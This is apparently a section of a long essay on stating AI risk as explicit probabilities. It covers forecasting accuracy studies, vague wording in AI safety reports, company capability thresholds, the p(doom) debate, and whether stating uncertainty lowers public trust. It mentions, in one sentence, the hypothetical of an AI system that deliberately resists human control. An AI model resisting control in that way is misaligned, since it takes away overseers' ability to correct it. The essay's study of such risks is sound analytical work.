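The official scale does well for one with only seven phrases, reducing the accuracy of forecasters as a whole by less than 1%. It does better than seven equally wide categories, partly because its end categories are narrow. But it reduces accuracy much more for the best forecasters, whose judgements are the most valuable.

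The very large averages for superforecasters partly reflect how small their original errors were. A forecaster who gives a 2% chance to an event that doesn't happen scores 0.0004. Rounding that forecast to 25%, the midpoint of the lower half of the scale, raises the score to 0.0625, about 156 times as high. A few questions like this can dominate an average of percentages, so the medians are a better guide to the typical question.

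The results support moderately fine distinctions. Rounding the average superforecaster's estimates made them detectably less accurate when there were fewer than about 11 categories. That is far more than three, but it is no reason to think that most people can tell 63% from 64%. Once Friedman and colleagues controlled for overall accuracy, neither education nor skill with numbers predicted who could make fine distinctions. An hour's training in probability and working in a team both helped, so agencies could probably teach the skill.

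The study has two limits. People made their forecasts an average of 76 days before the questions closed, so the results can't show whether anyone can make such fine distinctions about AI in 2050. The forecasters also gave percentages, which the researchers rounded afterwards, and people who had to choose a phrase from the start might have thought about the questions differently. Friedman and colleagues reply that choosing the right phrase already requires an approximate number, which is true for anyone who follows the official definitions.

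### Why small probabilities need numbers

Coarse categories lose the most information near 0% and 100%. When superforecasters gave a probability of 14% or less, rounding to seven equal categories worsened their scores by 86% on average, compared with 2% for forecasts near 50%. Among all forecasters, the average loss for these low forecasts was only 3%, and rounding slightly improved scores on the typical question. Many of them were probably overconfident, so rounding helped by moving their forecasts away from 0%.

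The American scale starts at 1%, so an analyst whose estimate is 0.1% has no better phrase than "almost no chance", which also covers 4%. If the event would cost $10 billion, the expected loss is $10 million at 0.1% and $400 million at 4%. A $50 million safeguard that prevented the event would be well worth buying at 4% but not at 0.1%.

The official American scale would describe both of GovAI's estimates of the annual risk of a bioterrorist epidemic, 0.15% without AI and 1.0% with it, as "almost no chance". The Brier score barely registers errors in probabilities this small, so the small average loss of accuracy from using the scale understates the harm it could do in planning for disasters.

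Estimates this small may be badly wrong. A wide range beside the number would show this, but a vague phrase would hide both the estimate and its uncertainty.

### How AI assessments grade their claims

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio and colleagues, is the nearest AI equivalent to an IPCC assessment. It describes several paths to 2030, in which progress slows or plateaus, continues at its present rate, or speeds up. Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026) quotes the report as calling AI's overall trajectory "deeply uncertain". This is fair, but a government preparing for the fastest path needs to know whether its chance is nearer 5% or 40%. The more than 100 experts who contributed to the report may well disagree about the number, in which case the spread of their answers would also be useful.

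The finding that several developers could not rule out meaningful help with biological weapons is even vaguer than "a fair chance", because it fits any probability above zero. It can justify a precaution that takes little money or effort when the possible harm is enormous, but it doesn't help anyone decide which of two risks to deal with first.

The European Union asks for more explicit estimates. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) gives developers of the most advanced models a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers who follow the code must estimate the probability and severity of every systemic risk they identify, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. They use risk models, capability tests and monitoring of models in use to make these estimates.

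The code accepts words as well as numbers, so a developer can describe a risk as "unlikely" with a "high" impact. Unless developers define these terms, one might use "unlikely" for a 1% risk and another for a 30% risk, and regulators could not compare their assessments. A shared scale would solve much of this problem. Preferably, it would have more categories below 5% than the scale American analysts use.

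### Company thresholds and two decisions in 2026

AI companies' safety policies mostly rely on thresholds for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, and AISI judges that its own test of the two models supports that rating.

The rating is a claim about what the models can do. It gives no probability that someone will use them in a serious attack, and no estimate of the damage. It also doesn't show how far the models are above the threshold. "Critical" is OpenAI's top level, so a much more capable successor would get the same rating.

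Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress in AI research, which is met if the company either observes enough acceleration or expects it. In an amended filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic (November 2026) announced that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

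Someone who hears only that Anthropic "met" its threshold would probably assume that the company had measured the acceleration. Outsiders can check a measurement by asking for the data, but to check an expectation they need its probability and date, and "expect" could mean 55% or 95%. A policy should sensibly cover expected acceleration, because precautions take time to prepare, but the announcement would have been more useful with a number.

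Measurements can be just as uncertain. METR's estimate of a twofold acceleration at Anthropic, for example, allowed for a true figure of 1.3 or 3. If a policy set its threshold at exactly two, there would be roughly an even chance that the company had crossed it, which an announcement of "met" or "not met" would hide.

Decision-makers still need thresholds, because they must eventually either release a model or hold it back. A threshold set in advance also makes it harder for a company under commercial pressure to explain away a worrying result. It can come directly from a probability. If a precaution costs C and would prevent a loss of L, it is worth taking when

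p × L > C, or p > C/L.

A $20 million precaution against a $1 billion loss is worth its cost if the chance of the loss is above 2%. Anyone who knows the estimated probability can see how close the decision was and redo the calculation if the cost changes.

Thresholds on test scores should allow for error in the test. Suppose a model becomes dangerous when it can complete half of all tasks of a certain kind, and a developer tests it on 100 independent ones. The standard error is five percentage points, so a model exactly at the danger level would score below 50% about half the time. If the developer took precautions at scores of 42% or higher, it would catch about 95% of such models. It would also have more false alarms, since a model whose true rate is only 42% would trigger the precautions about half the time.

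### Rewriting a vague sentence

"AI could give novices significant help with dangerous laboratory work" is the kind of sentence that often appears in official documents. It would be hard to prove wrong, because "could" and "significant" have no fixed meaning. Active Site's laboratory trial provides enough evidence for a more useful version:

| Part | Rewritten version |
|---|---|
| Claim | Access to the best AI models of late 2026 at least doubles a novice's chance of completing a typical task like those in Active Site's trial, compared with the internet alone |
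| Probability | 25% |
| Range | 10% to 45% |
| Confidence | Low, because the main evidence is one trial of older models, and the researchers chose the relevant analysis after seeing some of the results |
| What would change it | A larger trial of current models. A 95% interval for the uplift entirely above two would raise the probability to 90% or more, and one entirely below two would cut it to 5% or less |

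The 25% figure starts from the trial's Bayesian estimate of a 1.42-fold uplift, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, there was about a 14% chance that the mid-2025 models at least doubled success. Raising this to 25% for current models is a judgement based on the finding by Rodriguez and colleagues that newer models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled the novices.

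The last row follows ODNI's advice to identify the indicators that would change a judgement. A critic who thinks current models help novices much more can dispute the step from 14% to 25%, and a large enough trial could show who was right.

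## Obstacles to graded estimates in public debate

The AI estimate that gets the most public attention, p(doom), usually comes without a date, a range or any reasons. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) quotes an interview in which Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, called 10% "not unreasonable" but added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". Critics see that admission as a reason to keep such numbers out of policy, while defenders think the estimates should be improved.

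### The case against p(doom)

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that a government must justify restricting what people may build, and that a probability estimate alone doesn't do this. If someone claimed an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, we would want to see the evidence before preparing for them.

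Forecasters can sometimes justify a number with comparable past cases. Motor insurers do this well, because their estimates might vary by only about 20% depending on which past accidents they use. People estimating the risk of extinction from AI have tried using the industrial revolution and the extinction of animal species as comparisons. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't use either to predict whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

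A tested theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has ever seen a catastrophic asteroid strike, but scientists can estimate the chance of one from thousands of small impacts and the physics of large explosions. No such theory exists for AI risk, because the risk depends on future technology and on how governments respond to it.

That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that forecasters' records can't show whose estimates are more accurate, because scoring rules barely penalise people who overestimate the probability of rare dangers. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one of them never gives an estimate below 1%. By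 their calculation, it would take about a trillion Brier-scored forecasts to show reliably that the other forecaster is better.

That number is so large because it is for two forecasters who answer different questions, so luck affects their scores far more than the tiny difference in skill does. If both answered the same questions, about 80,000 would be enough, including roughly 800 about events with a true chance below 1%. Larger exaggerations are easier to detect. If someone gives each of 300 independent disasters a 1% chance and none of them happens, the estimates were probably too high, because accurate ones would produce that result only about 5% of the time. AI forecasters can answer enough questions to make such tests practical, but a forecaster who did well on small disasters could still be wrong about extinction.

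Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that most published estimates are too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and within the AI safety community, stating a high p(doom) can signal commitment to the cause. Listeners interpret the numbers very differently. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called her view optimistic because her p(doom) was only 15%.

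### What defenders reply

Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, replies that people who refuse to give numbers still make forecasts. For example, Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development is likely to increase the risk of extinction, and Hickman asks by how much. One reader of their essay argued that if the risk is too uncertain to justify restrictions, it is also too uncertain to justify confidence that restrictions would backfire.

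Decisions can imply numerical estimates too. A government that rejects a $1 billion precaution against a $1 trillion disaster is acting as if the precaution would reduce the chance of disaster by less than 0.1 percentage points. This is an upper limit, and the government may have other reasons for refusing, such as doubts about its right to impose the cost. But stating the limit gives critics a specific number to challenge.

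Numbers also make it easier to see what people disagree about. Hickman imagines one person who puts the risk of extinction at one in a million and another who puts it at 10%. The first thinks there is a 1% chance of a very disruptive AI-assisted cyberattack, and would raise their estimate of extinction risk to 1 in 1,000 if it happened. The second thinks there is an 80% chance of such an attack, and would raise their estimate only to 10.2%.

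The example contains a mistake. A 1% chance of an event that would raise the risk to 1 in 1,000 contributes 1 in 100,000 by itself, which is ten times the first person's total estimate. Readers can find this mistake only because the estimates are numerical. They couldn't find it in "I'm not very worried, but a big cyberattack would change my mind".

Hickman also gives the example of Russia's invasion of Ukraine. In December 2021, forecasters on the website Metaculus put the chance of an invasion before 2023 at 34%. Their estimate rose to 45% in late January and 70% by 11 February, while well-known publications were still running articles that predicted no invasion. Russia invaded on 24 February. Hickman worked for Metaculus and chose a success, so the example is weak evidence of how accurate such forecasts usually are. But it shows that a regularly updated number can be easier to follow than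 a series of conflicting headlines.

### What the criticism leaves standing

The critics have a strong case against using a single figure for extinction risk to justify costly restrictions. Some forecasters also have misgivings about single figures. In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates calculated a 1.6% risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI, but the essay's main point was that averages mislead when the inputs are uncertain by several orders of magnitude.

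Narayanan and Kapoor also draw on *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2017), which distinguishes the probability of a judgement from the confidence behind it. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that extinction forecasts have a weak basis in evidence and that reasonable people disagree too widely about them. This is a good reason to state low confidence beside the number, but it doesn't show that omitting the number would be better.

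Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism applies much less to near-term forecasts. They accept that a good record of predicting AI milestones is evidence of skill at predicting more of them, but they are concerned about how the milestones are defined. Metaculus forecasters gave a 96% chance that machines would match human intelligence by 2040, but the question defined this by performance in graduate exams. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the 96% but thought the definition too weak to matter for policy.

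Conditional forecasts are also easier to check, provided that someone can observe whether the condition is met. A forecast of how many people will lose their jobs if companies adopt a certain kind of AI can be shown to be wrong within a few years. Likewise, once AI matched the top virologists, people could check whether experts had raised their estimates of epidemic risk as they had predicted they would.

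Harford sees promise in the Automated AI Risk Outlook because it also forecasts smaller losses, such as 1,000 deaths, which we can observe and might use to estimate the risk of larger ones. This resembles the asteroid method, which Narayanan and Kapoor accept. However, that method works because large and small asteroids obey the same physics. Deaths from faulty AI in hospitals could help predict larger accidents of the same kind, but we would learn little from them about an AI system that deliberately resisted human control.

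Even an accurate forecast can miss what matters. Harford describes planners at a mainframe computer company who carefully forecast world demand for computing power but didn't think seriously about whether it would come from mainframes or from laptops and games consoles. Similarly, a government with a perfectly accurate p(doom) would still not know which dangers to prepare for.

### Whether stating uncertainty lowers trust

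Officials and scientists often leave out uncertainty because they expect to lose the public's trust if they mention it. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this expectation in four online experiments with 4,249 people. In the first, participants read a figure, such as the number of unemployed people in Britain. Some saw only the estimate of 1,484,000, some also saw a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000), and others read that the number "could be somewhat higher or lower".

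Trust in the number averaged 4.31 out of seven with the range and 4.52 without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The verbal warning cut trust to 3.51. When van der Bles and colleagues pooled all four experiments, a range did lower trust in the number slightly, but the verbal warning lowered it more than three times as much. A range had almost no effect on trust in the people who produced the number. Adding only the word "estimated" didn't lower trust, but readers also failed to notice that the number was uncertain.

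The results were similar for immigration, a much more divisive subject, whatever participants already thought about it. In another experiment, 1,531 readers of a real BBC News article saw an unemployment rate of 3.9% with or without a range of 3.7% to 4.1%. The range made no significant difference to their trust in the figure, the statisticians or the journalist. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, found much the same in a survey experiment on COVID-19 statistics with 10,519 people.

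These studies concern facts about the present, and most of the ranges were narrow. The unemployment range extended only about 5% either side of the estimate, but the middle half of AI experts' estimates of extinction risk in the 2022 tournament spanned a factor of almost 50. A reader who learned of a spread that wide might reasonably trust an estimate less. The studies are good evidence that officials can safely publish ordinary margins of error, but weaker evidence about how people would react to very wide ones.

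Advice about the future seems to work similarly. *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018) reports 11 studies with 4,806 participants. Participants thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure", but not of those who gave probabilities or ranges. When choosing between two advisers, they more often chose the one whose advice was uncertain. An expert can therefore say "I put this at 30%, and here is why" without sounding unsure of the analysis.

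In *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice*, Gaertig and Simmons (2023) tested how people respond to advice that states its uncertainty, in 12 studies with 17,615 participants. In most of the studies, people predicted sports results, saw a statistical model's prediction and chose which of the two would determine their bonus. For example, some participants learned only that the model predicted 45 points in a game, while others also learned that it gave a 75% chance of between 30 and 60 points. In 11 of the 12 studies, people followed the advice more often when it came with a range, although the difference was sometimes slight and not always statistically significant. Few participants would have had a political stake in the answer, so the effect may be weaker for AI.

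### How numbers change decisions

Another worry is that numbers make guesses look scientific and encourage rash decisions. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser tested this in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (2017) with 407 national security officials and 3,017 people recruited online. Participants read about proposed actions, such as a raid to rescue hostages. Some read that the hostages were "likely" to be at the target, and others that the chance was 65%.

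Numbers tended to make people more cautious, though the evidence for officials is mixed. Among 199 officials who read one version of the hostage scenario, average support for the raid was 5.33 out of seven with words and 4.52 with numbers. Those who saw numbers were also more willing to wait for more information, by almost a full point. Online participants were less supportive with numbers too. In the main sample of 208 officials, however, the overall difference in support was only 0.10 and not statistically significant. The experiments showed no sign that numbers encourage recklessness.

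For AI, it isn't obvious which choice is cautious, because waiting for more information could mean delaying a model's release or a law that would restrict it. The experiment therefore gives neither side of the AI debate reason to expect that numbers will help its cause.

Numbers had a clearer drawback when participants made their own estimates. Officials who used percentages had Brier scores 14% worse than those who chose from seven phrases, because they gave more extreme answers. The least accurate people accounted for most of the difference, which was not significant in the more accurate half of each sample. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) found severe overconfidence in more than 60,000 judgements by officials from over 40 NATO allies and partners. When they gave statements a 90% chance of being true, only about 60% were, according to ScienceBlog's *Military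 Leaders Think They Know More Than They Do*. That implies a Brier score of 0.33, worse than the 0.25 they would have earned by answering 50% every time. Two minutes of training substantially improved their judgements, so training the people who write or use AI assessments would take little time.

### Messages about AI

Studies of messages about AI itself are less conclusive. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of 89 people before and after a Harvard University event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Afterwards, their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or severe disempowerment was 70%. Among people who had known little about the subject, 60% raised their estimates and nobody lowered them, while 20% of self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised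 them.

The study had no control group, the audience had chosen to attend, and Soares co-wrote the book. It still shows how easily a newcomer's p(doom) can change in one evening. Participants also became more confident, especially those whose estimates rose most. A survey of newcomers may therefore reflect the last argument they heard more than the risk itself.

Warnings about AI should help people judge when to rely on it, rather than simply make them trust it less. A warning that reduced trust equally in good and bad answers would not help anyone tell them apart. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) describes an experiment on chatbot health advice that measures people's general trust in chatbots separately from their confidence in deciding when to rely on one.

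### Who gains from certainty

People make forecasts for many reasons besides accuracy. Harford mentions Roger Babson, an early-20th-century economic forecaster who heavily advertised his successes even though his methods worked poorly. Anyone who makes ten bold predictions, each with a 30% chance of coming true, can expect about three successes to advertise.

AI companies can gain from both promises and warnings, because promises attract investors and warnings imply that the product is powerful. *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (O'Sullivan, 2025) criticises technology leaders for presenting superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can make it safe. An essay on Schneier on Security (2023) described a debate in which factions with different motives, some commercial and some related to national security, often promoted their views without acknowledging the alternatives.

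A warning from someone with a motive to exaggerate is weaker evidence, but it may still be true. Suppose a company would call for a slowdown 80% of the time if the danger were serious and 60% of the time if it were not. Its call should then raise an estimate of the probability of serious danger from 10% to about 13%. *The men building AI want us to fear it* (Samrat X and Sharma, 2026) similarly argues that AI leaders may have selfish reasons for supporting a slowdown, but that dismissing the danger for that reason could be catastrophic.

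Sceptics can also gain attention by sounding certain. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Williams (2026) distinguishes responsible scepticism from dismissing AI as fancy autocomplete or confidently predicting that it is about to "hit a wall". Campaigners on either side have little reason to say 15% when their supporters want to hear "certain" or "impossible". People who think AI is unimportant may not join the debate, so its participants probably hold stronger views than the public.

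Secrecy makes these problems worse. Anthropic's redactions in METR's assessment, for example, let optimists and pessimists each assume that the hidden details support them. Companies sometimes have good reasons for secrecy, since details of a dangerous capability could help attackers or competitors. But a company that chooses what to publish can mislead people without publishing anything false.

Political parties may disagree less about AI's effects than about what to do about them. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) reports surveys from 2022 and 2023 in which Republican and Democratic officials had fairly similar expectations of AI's impacts but differed more about government regulation. That gap seemed to be narrowing, and by 2023 a majority of the Republicans supported regulation. These surveys are too old to describe party politics now. Where the pattern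 still holds, better forecasts won't settle the argument, because the two sides already roughly agree on what to expect from AI and differ over the role of government.

### From the report to the headline

Careful estimates can lose their qualifications even when nobody wants to mislead. In February 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute summarised a survey on when AI would beat the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench, the institute's benchmark. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2033, and the institute's blog post called superforecasters the "most bullish" group.

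Good Judgment objected that many of those superforecasters had also said the result wouldn't mean much. They cited the benchmark's old human scores, its data-heavy questions, and the several AI systems that the institute tested every two weeks. One noted that some system would eventually pass by chance. If 20 systems each had an independent 5% chance of a lucky pass, there would be a 64% chance of at least one such pass.

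The full report included several of these reservations. The blog post said only that people debated the achievement's significance, without explaining why. An early date suggested great confidence in AI, but some respondents gave one because they doubted the test. The institute could have avoided this with one more sentence, such as "Many who expect an early win think the benchmark favours machines."

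The complaint doesn't show that the superforecasters' dates were too early. The best AI system had probably matched their score by July, sooner than even the supposedly bullish group expected. The group's doubts about the benchmark were still reasonable.

### The missing quadrant

Public debate often treats opinions about AI as points on one line, from hype to dismissal. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) instead separates how seriously a person takes AI's potential to transform society from how seriously they take the bottlenecks that slow its effects, such as regulation and the time organisations need to change.

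Many AI company leaders take AI's potential seriously but neglect the bottlenecks. Kapoor and colleagues think some of the industry's strongest critics do the same, because they focus on slowing the technology itself. Others take the bottlenecks seriously but want to protect existing institutions from change. Kapoor and colleagues think too few people take both seriously, and they have founded a research organisation to do so.

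Kapoor and colleagues illustrate the difference with medicine. An enthusiast might say that superintelligence will soon cure nearly all diseases. A critic might reply that clinical trials take years, however quickly AI discovers drugs. They agree with the critic about the delay but ask whether trials could become faster without becoming less safe. That question can lead to useful policy whichever side is right about superintelligence.

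Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* compared AI to electricity and the internet, which it counts as normal technologies even though both transformed society. Their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), argues that technical progress is easier to predict than its social effects. It cites a scenario for the years to 2026 that Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of *AI 2027*, wrote in 2021. The scenario's technical predictions were strikingly accurate, but Kokotajlo accepted that its predictions about society mostly pointed in the wrong direction.

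The two questions make it easier to state a graded view. Someone can give AI a 70% chance of reaching a certain capability by 2030 and, if it does, a 10% chance of doubling economic growth within five years. The economists who expected growth of only 3.5% even with rapid AI progress would fit well in this quadrant. But Kapoor and colleagues state their position in words such as "quickly" and "dramatic", so no one can score it until it includes probabilities and dates. They have begun to test one part of it by asking AI agents to do open-ended research. Expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers, and Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the test with better models.

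### Moderation is not calibration

Events can favour an extreme, so a position between two extremes can be poorly calibrated even if it sounds reasonable. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by the deadline, and domain experts gave it 8.6%. A forecast halfway between them would have been about 5.5%. AI reached the gold standard in time, so this compromise would have been less accurate than the experts' forecast, which was itself far too low.

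The midpoint also depends on who joins the argument. If one side says 0% and the other says 20%, the midpoint is 10%. If the second side starts saying 60%, the midpoint rises to 30% without any new evidence. A commentator who always takes the midpoint lets the most extreme participants determine the estimate.

Williams, who is broadly sympathetic to scepticism, accepts this objection. Williams uses "superintelligence perspective" for the view that AI will soon automate its own development, far surpass people and transform the world within a few years. Williams grants that people who hold this view have often predicted AI's capabilities better than their critics. In November, a mathematician at Anthropic, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Williams knows of no decisive argument against the superintelligence perspective and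 thinks governments should take seriously the possibility that it is right.

Williams doubts this perspective mainly because changes as large and fast as it predicts almost never happen. That supports a low starting estimate, but evidence can raise it a long way. If the starting estimate is 1%, and the evidence is 50 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, the estimate should rise to about 34%. That figure comes from the starting estimate and the evidence, not from a compromise between believers and sceptics, and more evidence could move it to 95% or back to 1%.

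An extreme view may also be partly right. Williams thinks the best sceptical arguments challenge the speed and scale of the predicted changes more than their direction. Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario predicted technological developments well but social ones badly. A calibrated forecaster might therefore agree with the enthusiasts about test scores in 2028 and with the sceptics about employment that year, while thinking both sides too confident about 2040.

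### Three remedies

Public scorekeeping would increase the penalty for exaggeration. Suppose a commentator privately gives an event a 30% chance but publicly says 95%. The expected Brier score is 0.63, three times as bad as the 0.21 for an honest answer. Few commentators face this penalty now, because they avoid dates and nobody records their misses. Newspapers could ask regular contributors for a few dated probabilities a year and publish every result, which would stop contributors from advertising only their successes, as Babson did.

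The 2022 tournament showed that we can't use scores on short-range questions to judge whom to trust about extinction. Scorekeeping would mainly improve debate about the next few years, the period most policy decisions apply to. It could discourage experts from taking part unless editors made clear that honest forecasters often give probabilities like 70% to events that don't happen.

Tournaments between opposing camps have a more limited benefit. The 2023 adversarial collaboration barely narrowed the camps' disagreement about AI catastrophe, but it identified near-term events that would change some participants' minds. Organisers should therefore judge such a project by whether it finds good questions, and not expect agreement.

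Policies tied in advance to measurable triggers can help people act without agreeing on a probability. Suppose a law would impose $10 billion of safety costs if AI passed a specified test by 2029. Legislators who give that a 5% chance expect the law to cost $0.5 billion, and can vote for it because they think it will probably never take effect. Those who give it an 80% chance expect a cost of $8 billion, but can still vote for the law because they think the protection will probably be necessary.

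A trigger for regulation has to measure the right thing. When Anthropic published a chart of how much work it delegates to AI, Narayanan warned that delegating tasks is not the same as automating a whole process, and that neither necessarily brings faster progress or self-improving AI. Narayanan thinks regulators should focus on closed-loop self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without human involvement, rather than on the computing power used to train a model. Computing power is easier to measure, but a threshold based on it could cover harmless systems and miss dangerous ones. Closed-loop self-improvement is more directly related to the danger, but outsiders would need access to a company's records to detect it.

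The trigger also has to come early enough. If time horizons double every 3.6 months and a safeguard takes a year to put in place, then by the time it is ready, AI will be able to complete tasks about ten times as long. A government that considers a 1,000-hour horizon dangerous should therefore start preparing at about 100 hours. It would also need tests that can measure horizons of that length, and METR's tests cannot yet do so reliably.
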